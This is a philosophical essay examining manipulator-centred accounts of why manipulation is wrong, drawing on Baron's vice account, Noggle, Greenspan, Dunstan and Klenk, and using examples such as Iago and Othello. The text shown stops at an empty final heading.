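# Manipulator-Centred Explanations of Why Manipulation Is Wrong: Character, Motive and Attitude, in People and in AI Systems

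## What manipulation is, and what a manipulator-centred explanation claims

Manipulation is a way of influencing what someone does, thinks or feels that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. Everyday examples include guilt trips, nagging and flattery with a purpose. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common and why using them is wrong. Many explain the wrong by looking at the target, the person the manipulator tries to influence, and point to harm, lost autonomy or an induced mistake. Others look at the manipulator and point to a vice, a bad motive, bad faith, or indifference to whether the target reasons well.

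The stock example of manipulation is Iago's treatment of Othello, which *Introduction and overview of chapters* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) calls a paradigm. Iago wants the general Othello to believe, falsely, that his wife Desdemona is sleeping with Cassio, a lieutenant who has lost his post. Most of Iago's method appears in Act 3, scene 3 of the Folger Shakespeare Library's *Othello*. Cassio, who has asked Desdemona to plead for him, slips away uneasily when Othello comes in. Iago remarks that he doesn't like that, then takes it back when Othello asks what he said. He echoes Othello's questions until Othello suspects him of hiding some dreadful thought. He declares his love for Othello and warns him against jealousy. He advises Othello to keep Cassio waiting and to note whether Desdemona pleads hard for Cassio, which Iago has just watched her do. Then he gets a handkerchief that Othello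 once gave Desdemona, plans to leave it in Cassio's lodging, and tells Othello that he has seen Cassio wipe his beard with it. By the end of the scene, Othello has vowed to kill Desdemona.

Iago isn't rationally persuading Othello, even though he supplies some reasons when Othello asks for them. A rational persuader offers considerations that he himself takes to bear on the question, whereas Iago picks his for their effect. Alone on stage, he observes that "trifles light as air" will strike a jealous man as proof.

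Manipulation also differs from coercion. A coercer leaves the target only one acceptable option and needs the target to recognise this. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, note that one can harm a lunatic who cares nothing for reasons, but not coerce him. Iago threatens nobody, though Othello threatens to kill him if he fails to prove the charge. Othello keeps all the options he had before, but is badly wrong about which of them he has reason to take.

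(In the literature on free will, "manipulation" usually means the wholesale reprogramming of a person's mind, by brain surgery or magic or brainwashing, and that is a different subject.)

### Three families of definition

Iago's method is only one form of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with ten tactics that a man called Irving might try on a woman called Tonya when honest argument has failed. He might charm her, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgement, or threaten to sulk. Most accounts of what these tactics share fall into three rough groups.

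According to the first family of accounts, manipulation bypasses or damages the target's reasoning. A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation might say that 90% of patients survive it rather than that 10% die. The two statements carry the same information, but there is some evidence that patients agree more often when they hear the first. A strict reading of "bypass" fits hypnosis and subliminal advertising, at least as people imagine them, but excludes all ten of Irving's tactics, since Tonya still deliberates. If the word covers any non-rational influence, however, then a man who wears a good suit to a job interview is also bypassing the interviewer's reasoning. Some philosophers therefore speak of interference instead. Massimo Renzo holds that the manipulator exploits the target's ability to respond to reasons to make her respond to them badly.

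In the second family, manipulation is trickery, of which lying is only one kind. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, pictured the manipulator as adjusting another person's beliefs, desires and emotions like levers, each with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and the ones a person attends to should be relevant to the matter in hand. Desires should follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and make things stand out only as much as they deserve to. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Paul, who dislikes Mary, manipulates Peter when he tries to make him angry at her for cancelling a picnic, when the occasion calls for only a little sadness. Hansel manipulates Gretel when he sulks on her turn to choose the restaurant, to make his own preference weigh more with her than it should.

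Iago works on Othello's beliefs and emotions together. Noggle writes that Iago brings Othello to the false belief without lying outright, which is true of the first half of the scene. By the end Iago is lying, since he claims to have seen Cassio with a handkerchief that he himself has only just snatched from his wife. The account covers both halves, so this inaccuracy matters little.

Noggle holds that the relevant ideals are the manipulator's own, by analogy with lying. Someone who asserts what he believes to be false has lied even if it turns out to be true. In the same way, someone who tries to move another person away from what he believes is ideal has acted manipulatively even if he is mistaken about the ideal. It follows that no technique is manipulative in itself. A speaker who describes starving children in vivid detail is not manipulating her listener if she wants him to feel as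 sad as she thinks the facts warrant, but she is if she thinks the sadness is misplaced. Nor is a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear a manipulator, because he thinks the fear is warranted, although Noggle adds that what he does may be worse than manipulation. Noggle concedes that some people find this sort of result hard to accept.

The third family treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. For example, a teenager nags for a new phone until the parent gives in to make it stop. The teenager hides nothing and plants no false belief. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave a medical example in which a patient who isn't convinced he needs a drug takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. Such cases are difficult for the trickery account to explain. As Jongepier and Klenk point out, a person who applies emotional pressure often gives the target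 a good reason to yield, so the target can yield without any faulty belief, desire or emotion. But not all manipulation is pressure, since insinuation alone can lead someone astray, and most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works that way.

Manipulation could be defined as either trickery or pressure. That definition gets most cases right, but it doesn't explain why we have one word for two such different things. Noggle more recently proposed, in a 2025 book, that both work by inducing a mistake, since people who give in to manipulative pressure act against their own better judgement. This may be right, but it is not obvious that the parent who buys the nagging teenager a phone is being weak-willed, since buying it may by then be the sensible thing to do.

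Another place to look for the common element is the person doing the influencing. Iago and the teenager use very different means, for very different stakes, but something similar may be wrong with how each goes about getting what he wants from someone else.

### Which influences are manipulative, and why they are wrong

A common element of that kind could answer either of two questions, which are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them the identification question (which influences are manipulative?) and the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). The answer to one limits the answer to the other. For example, someone who defines manipulation as every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and says that manipulation is always wrong, has ruled out every form of influence except argument, which hardly anyone wants to do.

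Settling the second question by definition doesn't help either. If "manipulative" just meant "wrongful", saying that a sales pitch was wrong because it was manipulative would explain nothing. Allen Wood has made this sort of objection, and most philosophers agree with him.

On Noggle's 1996 account, whether an act is manipulative depends entirely on what the manipulator intends. But Noggle explains why manipulation is wrong by appeal to the target's aims as a rational and moral agent, which include believing what is true and acting on her own reasoning. On his view, trying to thwart those aims treats her as less than a person. So a philosopher can include the manipulator's state of mind in the definition of manipulation without holding that a bad state of mind is what makes it wrong.

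Views differ on how wrong manipulation is. Suppose that Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and that Irving, who is interrogating her, manipulates her into revealing where it is. If manipulation were absolutely wrong, he ought not to do it, however many people would die. A more common view is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed. Irving may then manipulate Tonya, but he would have a reason to use an honest method if one worked as well. A weaker view is that manipulation is only prima facie wrong. It is presumed to be wrong, but where that presumption fails, the manipulation does not count against the act at all. For example, an athlete who sends an opponent the wrong way with a feint does not need to justify it. The two views combine naturally into the view that some manipulation is not wrong at all and the rest is pro tanto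 wrong.

Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, denies that manipulation is even pro tanto wrong. He argues that deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy are each missing from some cases, so none of them can make manipulation as such wrong. He adds that people constantly use manipulation as a "social lubricant", to get past one another's fears and awkwardness where argument would only make things worse. Much here depends on how broadly one uses the word. Cohen counts it as manipulation to soothe someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation can go better, and a person with a narrower concept could agree that this is harmless but call it tact. Still, anyone who thinks that manipulation as such is pro tanto wrong has to name a feature present in every case, and a fault in the manipulator is one candidate.

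### The manipulator-centred claim

A manipulator-centred explanation answers the evaluation question by attributing the wrongness of manipulation, when it is wrong, to the manipulator's character, motives or attitude toward the target. The familiar alternatives give other reasons why, for example, Iago wrongs Othello. On the harm explanation, the reason is that he wrecks Othello's life. On the autonomy explanation, it is that he interferes with Othello's power to direct his own life by his own judgement. On the Kantian explanation, it is that he uses Othello, and in particular Othello's capacity to reason, as a mere means to his own end.

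Explanations based on harm or autonomy are plainly target-centred. The Kantian explanation is harder to classify, because "using" someone describes what the manipulator is doing as much as what happens to the target. These explanations can also be combined. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation is wrong on Kantian grounds, such as the insult to a person's dignity, and also on welfarist grounds, because the manipulator substitutes his own choice for that of someone who probably knows more about her own life than he does.

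One reason to look beyond the target when explaining why manipulation is wrong is that it sometimes leaves the target no worse off. Suppose that Tonya has decided, freely and after much thought, to leave an abusive partner, and Irving manipulates her out of going back. She is better off and is doing what she had chosen to do, yet it would have been better if Irving had found a straightforward way to help. A defender of the autonomy explanation can reply that Irving overrode her judgement for an afternoon to protect it for years, and that reply may be adequate.

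Moti Gorin gives a harder case, which Jongepier and Klenk retell. A politician who cares nothing about the environment learns that her voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office. The voters now hold reasonable views on good grounds, so if she has wronged them, it is hard to find the wrong in what happened to their reasoning. One may doubt that she has wronged them, or that this is manipulation. But people who feel that something is off about her tend to explain it by talking about her.

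If the fault is in the manipulator, it could be any of several things. It might be a character trait. Baron's *Manipulativeness* treats being manipulative as a vice, at one extreme from a virtuous mean. It might be an intention, such as the intention to lead someone astray. It might be concealment, where the manipulator pursues one aim while letting the target believe the aim is something else. Michael Klenk thinks it is indifference, in that the manipulator chooses a means because it works and does not care whether it shows the target any reasons. It might also be a kind of disloyalty. Patricia Greenspan's *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003) traces part of the objection to manipulation to a violation of trust. Iago has nearly all of these faults, so he is a poor test of which proposal is right. A better test is someone who has one of the faults and not the others.

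Designed systems pose a problem for all of the proposals. A program that tries out notifications and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention longest may influence them much as a manipulator would, without having any character, intention, hidden aim, attitude or loyalty that could be at fault.

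## Manipulativeness as a vice of character

Most people manipulate someone now and then without being manipulative. Marcia Baron's *Manipulativeness*, her 2003 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, is about what the manipulative person is like rather than what a manipulative act is. She considers the trait a vice and uses Aristotle's theory of virtue to work out why.

### The doctrine of the mean

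Aristotle sets out his theory of virtue in Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A virtue is a settled habit of choosing well about some kind of feeling or action. It lies between two vices, one of excess and one of deficiency. In danger, the coward feels too much fear, the foolhardy man feels too much confidence, and the courageous man falls between them.

The right amount depends on the person and the situation, so it need not be halfway between too much and too little. If ten pounds of food is too much for a man and two pounds is too little, a trainer won't automatically order six, because six might be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. Someone can also miss the mean by being angry at the wrong person, on the wrong occasion or in the wrong way.

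Aristotle also distinguishes what people do from what they are like. A man can write a grammatical sentence by luck, or because someone dictated it, without knowing any grammar. Similarly, he can do what a just man would do without being just. To be just, he has to know what he is doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a stable character. People acquire both good and bad characters by practice.

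The doctrine does not apply to every action. Aristotle denies that theft, adultery or murder can be done in the right amount, to the right person or at the right time. These acts are bad in themselves, and their names imply this.

### Baron's account

In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Baron applies the doctrine to influencing what other people do: how far to do it, how, when, to whom and for what sorts of ends. Manipulativeness is the vice at one extreme. The vice at the other extreme is holding back advice that might help, or not trying to stop someone from doing something very dangerous, such as driving home drunk.

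It matters that she chose influence, not manipulation, as the area in which people can do too much or too little. Nearly everyone agrees that there is a right amount of influence, but anyone who thinks manipulation is like theft would deny that there is a right amount of manipulation, and so would reject an account that required one. Including the opposite vice, too little influence, also helps because it shows why the cure for manipulativeness isn't to leave people alone. A man who hands his drunk friend the car keys doesn't show him respect by declining to influence him.

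Two faults make the excess a vice. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, quotes Baron's description of the manipulative person, who is "too ready" to think it appropriate to orchestrate things so that others do what he wants and, where it is appropriate, too ready to use means that he shouldn't. A person can have either fault without the other. A manager who wants an employee to move to another city might arrange for her to keep bumping into people who love it there. He may never tell her anything false, but he has no business arranging where she lives. A mother who wants her son to see a doctor about a lump is right to try to influence him, but she shouldn't do it by telling him that his dead father would be ashamed of him.

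Baron's wording allows for acceptable ways of steering people, and she looks at forms of manipulativeness that some people regard as virtuous. Greenspan describes conduct they might have in mind, such as a teacher feigning uncritical enthusiasm for her subject so that beginners won't give up on it, or someone cheering up a gloomy friend by steering his attention to what is going well. Greenspan thinks both are within the authority we ordinarily give to teachers and friends.

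Baron doesn't think manipulation is like theft, either. In a 2014 chapter that Dunstan discusses, she describes an estate agent who scents a house with vanilla before a viewing, and she finds nothing objectionable in this. Dunstan, who thinks all manipulation wrongs its target to some extent, replies that an agent who does this sincerely isn't manipulating anyone, because the smell helps buyers imagine the house as a home, much as tidying or furnishing it would. This reply is rather generous to the agent, since buyers don't get the smell with the house. But the example gives Baron little support either, because anyone who is sure the scent is harmless can decline to call it manipulation.

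The virtue between the two extremes has no everyday name. Aristotle had the same problem with, for instance, the person who wants honour just as much as he should. But we can describe the virtue by the area it governs. Someone who has it speaks up when the matter is serious enough and she is close enough to the person. She uses means she would be willing to explain to him, and she knows when the decision is his. "Tact" covers part of this and "frankness" another, though plenty of tactful people never say what needs saying. Aristotle adds that where the middle has no name, the people at the extremes lay claim to it. The same happens with influence, where the meddler thinks of himself as caring and the man who hands over the car keys will say that he respects his friend's choices.

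### A friend about to go back

We can test Baron's three positions on the case of Irving, whose friend Tonya is tempted to go back to her abusive partner.

In the deficient position, Irving sees Tonya's packed bag in her hall and says nothing, because it's her life. In the excessive position, he lies to her that her former partner has already moved another woman in, and gets her sister to ring in tears just as Tonya means to leave. He hasn't tried talking to her, because this is quicker. If Irving has the virtue, he tells her he thinks she is making a mistake, reminds her of the reasons she gave for leaving her former partner, and offers her his spare room for as long as she wants it. If she still means to go, he makes sure she knows she can ring him at three in the morning.

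The right amount depends on the circumstances, as it does with food. A colleague who barely knew Tonya would be intruding if he did everything Irving does in the last version. If her partner nearly killed her last time, Irving should push harder and longer than he otherwise would.

The account does well so far, but it is less clear what to say when the honest conversation fails. Suppose Irving has tried all of that, and only the lie about the other woman will keep Tonya at home tonight. He tells it reluctantly. He doesn't seem manipulative, since he was far from too ready to lie. Perhaps a person with the virtue would have done the same.

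Still, most people would think that he owes Tonya an explanation afterwards, and probably an apology. If manipulation is wrong because of the vice, and Irving doesn't have the vice, it is hard to see what he would be apologising for. In the 2014 chapter, Baron grants that manipulating someone who is deaf to reason usually leaves a "moral residue", even when it isn't wrong. Dunstan takes her to mean that we wish the situation had been different. He compares it to throwing away a broken appliance that nobody can recycle, which is a pity but not a wrong. The comparison doesn't fit Tonya's case well, because nobody owes an appliance an apology. Irving's character is good, so it doesn't explain why he would owe her one. The explanation seems to lie in what he did to her.

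### Whether the vice picks out manipulation

Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises a different problem. Manipulation isn't the only way to influence people too much. A mugger does so by coercion. A man who has become a vegan does so if he emails his brother a new argument every morning, long after his brother has asked him to stop, even if the arguments are excellent. Neither is manipulating anyone, but both count as manipulators if manipulation is whatever expresses an excess of influence.

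One reply is that Baron was describing a trait, manipulativeness, and never meant to define manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk cite the same address for the view that manipulation is "too varied" to have core cases. Greed can similarly lead a person to steal, cheat his business partner or take more than his share of food, and an account of greed doesn't have to define theft.

This is fair, but the objection also applies to the trait. We would normally call the mugger a thug and the vegan a pest, rather than call either of them manipulative. So "too much influence" is too broad even as a description of manipulativeness.

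A better reply is that several vices can lie at the same extreme. Aristotle allows for this, since he distinguishes the man who has too little fear from the man who has too much confidence. Baron asks in her own summary of the address what "vice or vices" lie opposite manipulativeness, so she has no objection to more than one on a side. Bullying and badgering could then be separate vices alongside manipulativeness, each a different way of overdoing influence. Baron's description of the manipulative person as someone who orchestrates things also helps, because the mugger and the vegan are both direct.

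It has a drawback, however. The manipulative person now differs from the bully and the pest in the kind of means he uses. Identifying those means requires an account of manipulative influence, such as one based on trickery or pressure, and the doctrine of the mean doesn't provide one. Noggle suggests combining Baron's remarks about the manipulator's frame of mind with a more specific account of the influence, which is roughly what Klenk's appeal to indifference does.

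### Good people who manipulate once

A father who is normally straight with his daughter wants her to come home for Christmas. He is tired and losing the argument, so he says that her grandmother, who is in excellent health, may not have many Christmases left, and the daughter comes.

One such remark doesn't make him a manipulative man, which by Aristotle's standard takes a formed and stable character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* also describes conditions between virtue and vice. One of them is incontinence, in which a person knows what he ought to do but gives in to temptation. At worst the father is incontinent. Yet his daughter has much the same complaint against him as she would if he did this every year. If the wrong were in his character, her complaint about a single remark should be weaker or disappear.

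A defender of the vice account can say that the father did a manipulative thing without being a manipulative person, because an act may be typical of manipulative people even when the person doing it isn't one of them. Aristotle similarly counts an act as just if it is what a just man would do. Some virtue ethicists base a theory of right action on this idea.

That sorts the act into the right category but doesn't explain what is wrong with it. If the things manipulative people typically do are wrong just because manipulative people do them, the daughter has learned nothing about why she should mind. If they are wrong because they mislead people or put unfair pressure on them, then that reason applies directly to the father's remark, and we don't need his character to explain what is wrong with it. Aristotle himself says that people become just by doing just acts, which suggests that one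 can recognise a just act before anyone has a just character.

This seems to be the most serious problem for the view that the vice makes manipulation wrong, but it does not affect Baron's account of the trait. How far the daughter should trust the next thing her father tells her about her grandmother depends a great deal on whether he is manipulative.

### Manipulation by people without power

The account also has to deal with people who manipulate because they have no other option. Greenspan notes that people often recommend manipulation to women in particular, at least where women can't pursue their aims openly. Greenspan also gives the example of an employee who has to get a proposal past a boss who would never consider it if he knew whose it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who suggests that prisoners' manipulation may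 be a normal, low-key way of fighting back against a system that has taken their freedom, and not a pathology. Children, a more familiar case, often have no other way of getting what they want that works as well.

It would be harsh to say that all of these people show a vice. If manipulation doesn't always show a vice, then a vice can't be what makes it wrong in every case where it is wrong.

Baron's framework answers the charge of harshness well, because it treats the mean as relative to the person. A husband who could simply ask his wife for money, but sulks until she offers it, is too ready to manipulate. A wife who flatters her husband so that he'll pay for the children's shoes may not be too ready to manipulate if he controls all their money, because she has fewer ways of influencing him.

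Greenspan reaches a similar verdict for a different reason. On this view, the target of manipulation typically has a complaint about unfair terms of social exchange, something like a complaint about price-fixing. Terms that already unfairly favoured the target undercut that complaint, and Greenspan calls manipulation that makes up for such unfairness "compensatory". This doesn't license everything that weak people do. Greenspan also writes of "the tyranny of the weak", as when someone provokes a teacher in front of a sympathetic group, so that the teacher must either put up with the abuse or look like the aggressor.

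The difficult boss also appears in Baron's 2014 chapter, as a supervisor so arrogant that he dismisses every idea unless he believes he thought of it, so his staff drop hints until he believes an idea is his. Baron borrows the philosopher P. F. Strawson's notion of an "objective attitude", which means regarding someone as a person to manage or handle rather than reason with. She thinks the supervisor's behaviour makes it appropriate to take this attitude towards him to a small degree. But she worries that emphasising this could lead people to treat everyone who disagrees with them as impossible to reason with.

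Dunstan isn't persuaded, arguing that the supervisor can still reason and is merely believing whatever suits his ego. He compares the supervisor with Mary, who thinks it bad luck to pass someone on a narrow staircase. John has given her several good arguments against this and she still believes it, but that doesn't entitle him to trick her out of it. Dunstan concludes that if the staff may trick the supervisor, it is because enough is at stake, and that they still wrong him.

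Dunstan is right that being unreasonable isn't enough. But Greenspan's account suggests a difference between the two cases that has little to do with the stakes. The supervisor decides which ideas get a hearing, and he has arranged matters so that an honest proposal can't succeed. Mary has done nothing like this to John. If this explanation is right, whether the staff are too ready to manipulate depends on how much power the supervisor has and how he uses it, as well as on the staff themselves.

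If people acquire characters by practice, someone who has to manipulate every day for twenty years will probably become good at it and stop noticing that she does it, so a reasonable response may become a trait. Aristotle offers a test of character that helps a little here, which is whether a person enjoys the act or finds it painful. A prisoner who dislikes having to play the guards off against each other, and stops once released, hasn't acquired the vice. One who goes on to treat his family the same way probably has, though prison may be much of the reason and we may blame him less for it.

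### Machiavellianism as a measured trait

Psychologists call a strong disposition to manipulate Machiavellianism, after the Renaissance writer who recommended such tactics to rulers. The standard early work on it is by Richard Christie and Florence Geis (1970). Their questionnaire, the MACH-IV, is still a popular measure of manipulative and deceptive behaviour, according to Wikipedia's *Manipulation (psychology)*. A ten-item scale from 2006 measures only the tendency to use emotions to control other people.

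A high score is some evidence of a disposition, but a single score can't show that the disposition is stable. To show that, researchers would have to test the same people years apart and check that high scorers manipulate more than others, both at home and at work. Clinical observation provides another kind of evidence. Bowers, who is sympathetic to prisoners, writes in the same paper that for some patients with personality disorders, manipulative behaviour is consistent, frequent and part of the disorder itself. That sounds like a stable trait in those patients, although it is weak evidence about the general population. The trait may not be a vice in their case, however, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such a disorder may reduce how much we should blame them.

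Baron's vice is being too ready to manipulate, and what counts as too ready depends on the person's other options. Even a questionnaire that perfectly measured readiness to manipulate therefore couldn't show on its own whether someone had the vice. A prisoner and a chief executive might get the same score, but that readiness might be excessive only in the chief executive, who, unlike the prisoner, could have got what he wanted by asking.

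## Intent, recklessness and bad faith

The father who mentioned his daughter's healthy grandmother acted manipulatively, though he isn't a manipulative man. If his character doesn't explain why the act was manipulative, perhaps his state of mind at the time does. In criminal law, someone who takes another person's umbrella, believing it to be his own, hasn't stolen it, because theft requires a certain state of mind as well as an act. Lawyers call this mental element mens rea. Baron borrowed the term for her 2014 chapter, *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation*, in which she asks what state of mind a person must have to be manipulating someone.

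### An aim and a lack of care

Her answer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is "a combination of intent and recklessness". The manipulator aims to get the other person to do what he wants, and he is reckless in how he goes about it. The aim is the positive half of the account, and the recklessness is the negative half because it consists in having too little concern for the other person as an agent who makes up her own mind.

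Neither an aim nor a lack of concern is enough on its own to make someone a manipulator. Dunstan mentions a handsome man whose looks make passers-by envious and may change how some of them behave. He influences them, but he isn't after anything. A man who complains to a friend every evening about his back, and never notices that she has cancelled a holiday to look after him, is careless of her, but he hasn't manipulated her if he only wanted to complain. Someone who asks a friend for a lift to the airport, and would happily take no for an answer, has an aim but doesn't lack concern, so he isn't manipulating the friend either.

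Baron's account doesn't require an intention to manipulate. The father was thinking about Christmas when he made his remark, not about manipulation. If people manipulated only when they saw what they were doing as manipulation, then anyone who thought of it as being honest about their feelings, or giving someone a little push, wouldn't be manipulating. Most people can find a description like that. Rudeness is similar, since people are often rude without meaning to be.

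Noggle's 1996 account is stricter than Baron's, since it requires the father to be trying to move his daughter's state of mind away from what he himself considers ideal. On Baron's account, he need only want her home and not much care how he gets her there. Baron's account better fits the teenager who nags his parents for a phone, since he probably has no opinion about which emotions would be ideal for them.

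Baron's formula also fits the mugger, so, like her account of the vice, it needs an account of the manipulator's means. But mens rea is only part of a crime, and theft, for example, also requires taking something.

### Joan's presents

Baron also holds that the manipulator needn't be aware of his aim. Kate Manne, in another chapter of the same 2014 volume, gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. Manne tells the story so that Joan seems to be trying to make her relatives feel guilty without consciously intending to.

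We can't find out whether Joan has such a motive by asking her, because she would honestly say no. We would have to look at the pattern, such as whether the presents get bigger when the visits stop and whether the nephew who rings every Sunday gets only a card. Dunstan makes a similar point about a man who says he loves all races equally but avoids people of other races wherever he can. His conduct is evidence about his mind, even if he says otherwise.

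Dunstan also describes a manipulator who only later realises what he was doing. Joe tells his wife Karen that she is up for promotion only because her supervisor fancies her, that her friends talk about her behind her back, and that she looks disgusting in her new clothes. When she divorces him, he vehemently denies that he ever manipulated her. After he is convicted of stalking her, he has counselling as part of his sentence and comes to see that he was belittling her to feel stronger himself. Dunstan distinguishes this from a change of mind, because Joe has discovered something that was already true of him. A man who once spread a belief that he no longer holds may regret it, but he can't decide afterwards that he was lying.

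Perhaps he has, but a man on a compulsory programme has reasons to accept his counsellor's account of him. The remarks are better evidence than the confession, because each left Karen with less confidence or fewer people to turn to.

Manne goes further and says that people can behave manipulatively "despite consciously intending not to". Suppose Joan begins to suspect that she is manipulating her relatives and resolves to stop. This year she sends each of them a small box of biscuits, with a note saying that nobody should feel they have to ring, as she is quite used to being on her own. She means it kindly, but most people who read that note would feel they had to ring her.

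Someone who thinks that manipulation requires a conscious intention can reply that Joan isn't manipulating anyone. Her relatives may feel manipulated, but people can also feel insulted when nobody has insulted them. This reply is consistent, but it makes self-deception an excuse. The less honest people were with themselves, the less they could count as manipulating anyone, and Joe would have been innocent of manipulation throughout his marriage. That seems a serious objection to requiring a conscious intention.

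Joan's case is compatible with manipulation requiring an aim. If she simply loves buying presents, and would send the same ones to relatives who visited every week, their guilt is an accident and she hasn't manipulated them. So the example supports the positive half of Baron's account, if an aim can be unconscious.

It causes more trouble for the negative half. In law, a reckless person disregards a risk that he is aware of. Joan may be reckless in this sense if she knows that lavish presents embarrass people and prefers not to think about why she keeps sending them. But if it has never occurred to her that the presents embarrass people, a lawyer would at most call her negligent. Baron's "recklessness" covers that case only if it means something looser, like carelessness.

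### Bad faith

Most people picture a manipulator as a schemer who, unlike Joan, acts in bad faith. This means that he presents himself as honestly offering reasons or advice while aiming only at an effect.

In another passage from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) describe how a person's influence becomes manipulative. This happens when his main intention is no longer to convince the other person "in a good faith manner" that what he wants would make sense by her own assessment of the outcomes. He now means to engineer her agreement by putting calculated pressure on whichever of her motives he thinks he can exploit. Many conversations change in this way. A son might begin by honestly telling his mother that the stairs are getting too much for her. An hour later he says it again because he has noticed that it makes her cry, and that she agrees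 to things when she cries.

But a person can lose good faith without acting in bad faith. The nagging teenager gave up trying to convince his parents days ago, but he doesn't pretend otherwise. Noggle retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who was famous for shaping animals' behaviour with rewards. His students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he took a step towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. They gave him no reasons or advice, so they can't have given them in bad faith. Only some manipulators, therefore, act in bad faith in the strict sense.

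Claudia Mills (1995) describes the attitude of those who do offer reasons. A persuader cares whether a reason justifies the conclusion, while a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad one will do just as well if it works. Mills also says that the manipulator knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones. These two descriptions usually go together, but not always. The politician who wins office with good environmental arguments that mean nothing to her is treating reasons as levers, and in bad faith, but she isn't passing off bad reasons as good.

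Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, counts this politician as a manipulator. He also gives a roughly opposite example. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden and, we may suppose, there is ample evidence in Biden's favour, but Bart can't take it in because of the sources he trusts. So Kelly appeals to Bart's fondness for donkeys, the emblem of Biden's party. Kelly believes his conclusion but uses an argument he knows is silly. Klenk isn't sure that this is manipulation. On Mills's description it plainly is, which seems right, since Bart would have good reason to be annoyed if he learned what Kelly thought of the donkey argument.

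The political theorist Keith Dowding builds a similar idea into his conditions for ideal democratic debate, which bar speakers from appealing to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. In *Power and persuasion* he distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether both sides share the reasons and by the persuader's intentions. The environmental politician doesn't meet his conditions, because the reasons she gives voters aren't reasons for her.

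Taken literally, the bar would also rule out a lot of good advice. A teetotaller can recommend a restaurant to a friend for its wine list. An atheist can remind a Catholic friend who is about to cut off her brother what her church teaches about forgiveness. Neither is pretending, as long as the friend knows their views. A more reasonable rule would require the speaker either to think the consideration is a reason for the listener or to make it plain that he is arguing from her premises rather than his own.

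Even a speaker who believes all her reasons has to choose which ones to give. A councillor with five honest reasons for wanting a cycle lane will probably talk to shopkeepers about passing trade and to parents about the school run. She picks each reason for its effect, as Iago does, but few people would call her a manipulator. Dowding concedes that his conditions are strict and that perhaps no actual debate fully satisfies them. He means them as a standard for judging how much manipulation a debate contains, and by that standard the councillor manipulates only slightly.

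### People who mean what they say

Bad faith is harder to find in people who believe their own message. Dunstan imagines a television preacher who warns that the end times are near and, on the same programme, sells emergency rations, shelters and weapons. The preacher is rich and has done this for ten years without the world ending. Most people would take her for a fraud, but she isn't one if she believes what she says. Jason Hanna raises the same problem with a cult leader who uses the usual recruiting tactics and sincerely thinks they help recruits see the truth.

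Dunstan replies that people can use insincere methods to spread a sincere message. One such method is "love bombing", in which members of a group shower a newcomer with affection so that he quickly trusts them. A leader who tells his followers to exaggerate how much they like the newcomer is telling them to deceive him, whatever the leader believes about salvation.

This is a good answer to many cases like Hanna's, but suppose the followers don't exaggerate. They adore every newcomer and lose interest when the next one turns up. Dunstan would say that this isn't love bombing, since genuine affection probably wouldn't stop, but that seems too optimistic. These followers aren't in bad faith. If they are manipulating the newcomer, it is because they badly want him to join and never ask whether a lonely man, three days into the warmest welcome of his life, is in a position to decide. Baron's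 account can explain what is wrong with that, at least if "recklessness" includes plain carelessness.

It may also explain the preacher better. Dunstan thinks the preacher's financial stake supports a presumption that she is insincere. The stake is some evidence of that, but people often come to sincerely believe what they profit from believing. Her continued selling counts more clearly against her, because ten years of failed warnings have given her reason to doubt them.

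### Children and people with personality disorders

A three-year-old who has learned that wailing a certain way gets him biscuits isn't acting in bad faith, because he isn't offering anyone reasons. His parents may still call him manipulative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a theory on which children can't act manipulatively would be counterintuitive. He easily fits the positive half of Baron's account, since he wants a biscuit, but fits the negative half less well. Although he shows no concern for his mother as an agent, he hardly has the idea of an agent yet, so it would be odd to call him reckless. He probably manipulates her in a thin sense, without this being a fault in him.

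Semec's *On Manipulation*, a set of slides from a personality disorder service, describes how this can become a way of life. Some children never share an understanding of a situation with someone else, or work towards a goal together. They learn that they can overcome their helplessness only by controlling other people, using whatever techniques they have, such as arguing, refusing to cooperate or harming themselves. If that is right, an adult with this history may have the manipulator's aim without bad faith, because she never learned that there was another way to get help.

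According to Akarinohon's *Mental manipulation*, the psychologist Marsha Linehan doubts that many such patients are manipulating anyone. She thinks that people with borderline personality disorder often act without thinking, out of intense pain, and that others mistake this for manipulation when it isn't deliberate enough to count. But if Joan can manipulate people without deliberating, a lack of deliberation doesn't show that these patients aren't manipulating anyone. A more relevant question is whether the behaviour has any aim that involves other people. Someone who harms herself in private and takes care to hide it isn't trying to influence anyone. If a nurse finds out and comes running, people who conclude that this was the purpose are mistaking an effect for an aim.

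Linehan's warning also shows a danger in Manne's view. If an honest denial doesn't rule out a manipulative motive, an unsympathetic observer can find one in almost any display of distress, and the patient has no way to answer the accusation. With Joan, we could at least check what happens to the presents when the visits resume. Anyone who accuses a patient of manipulation ought to have similar evidence.

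### One pitch, four states of mind

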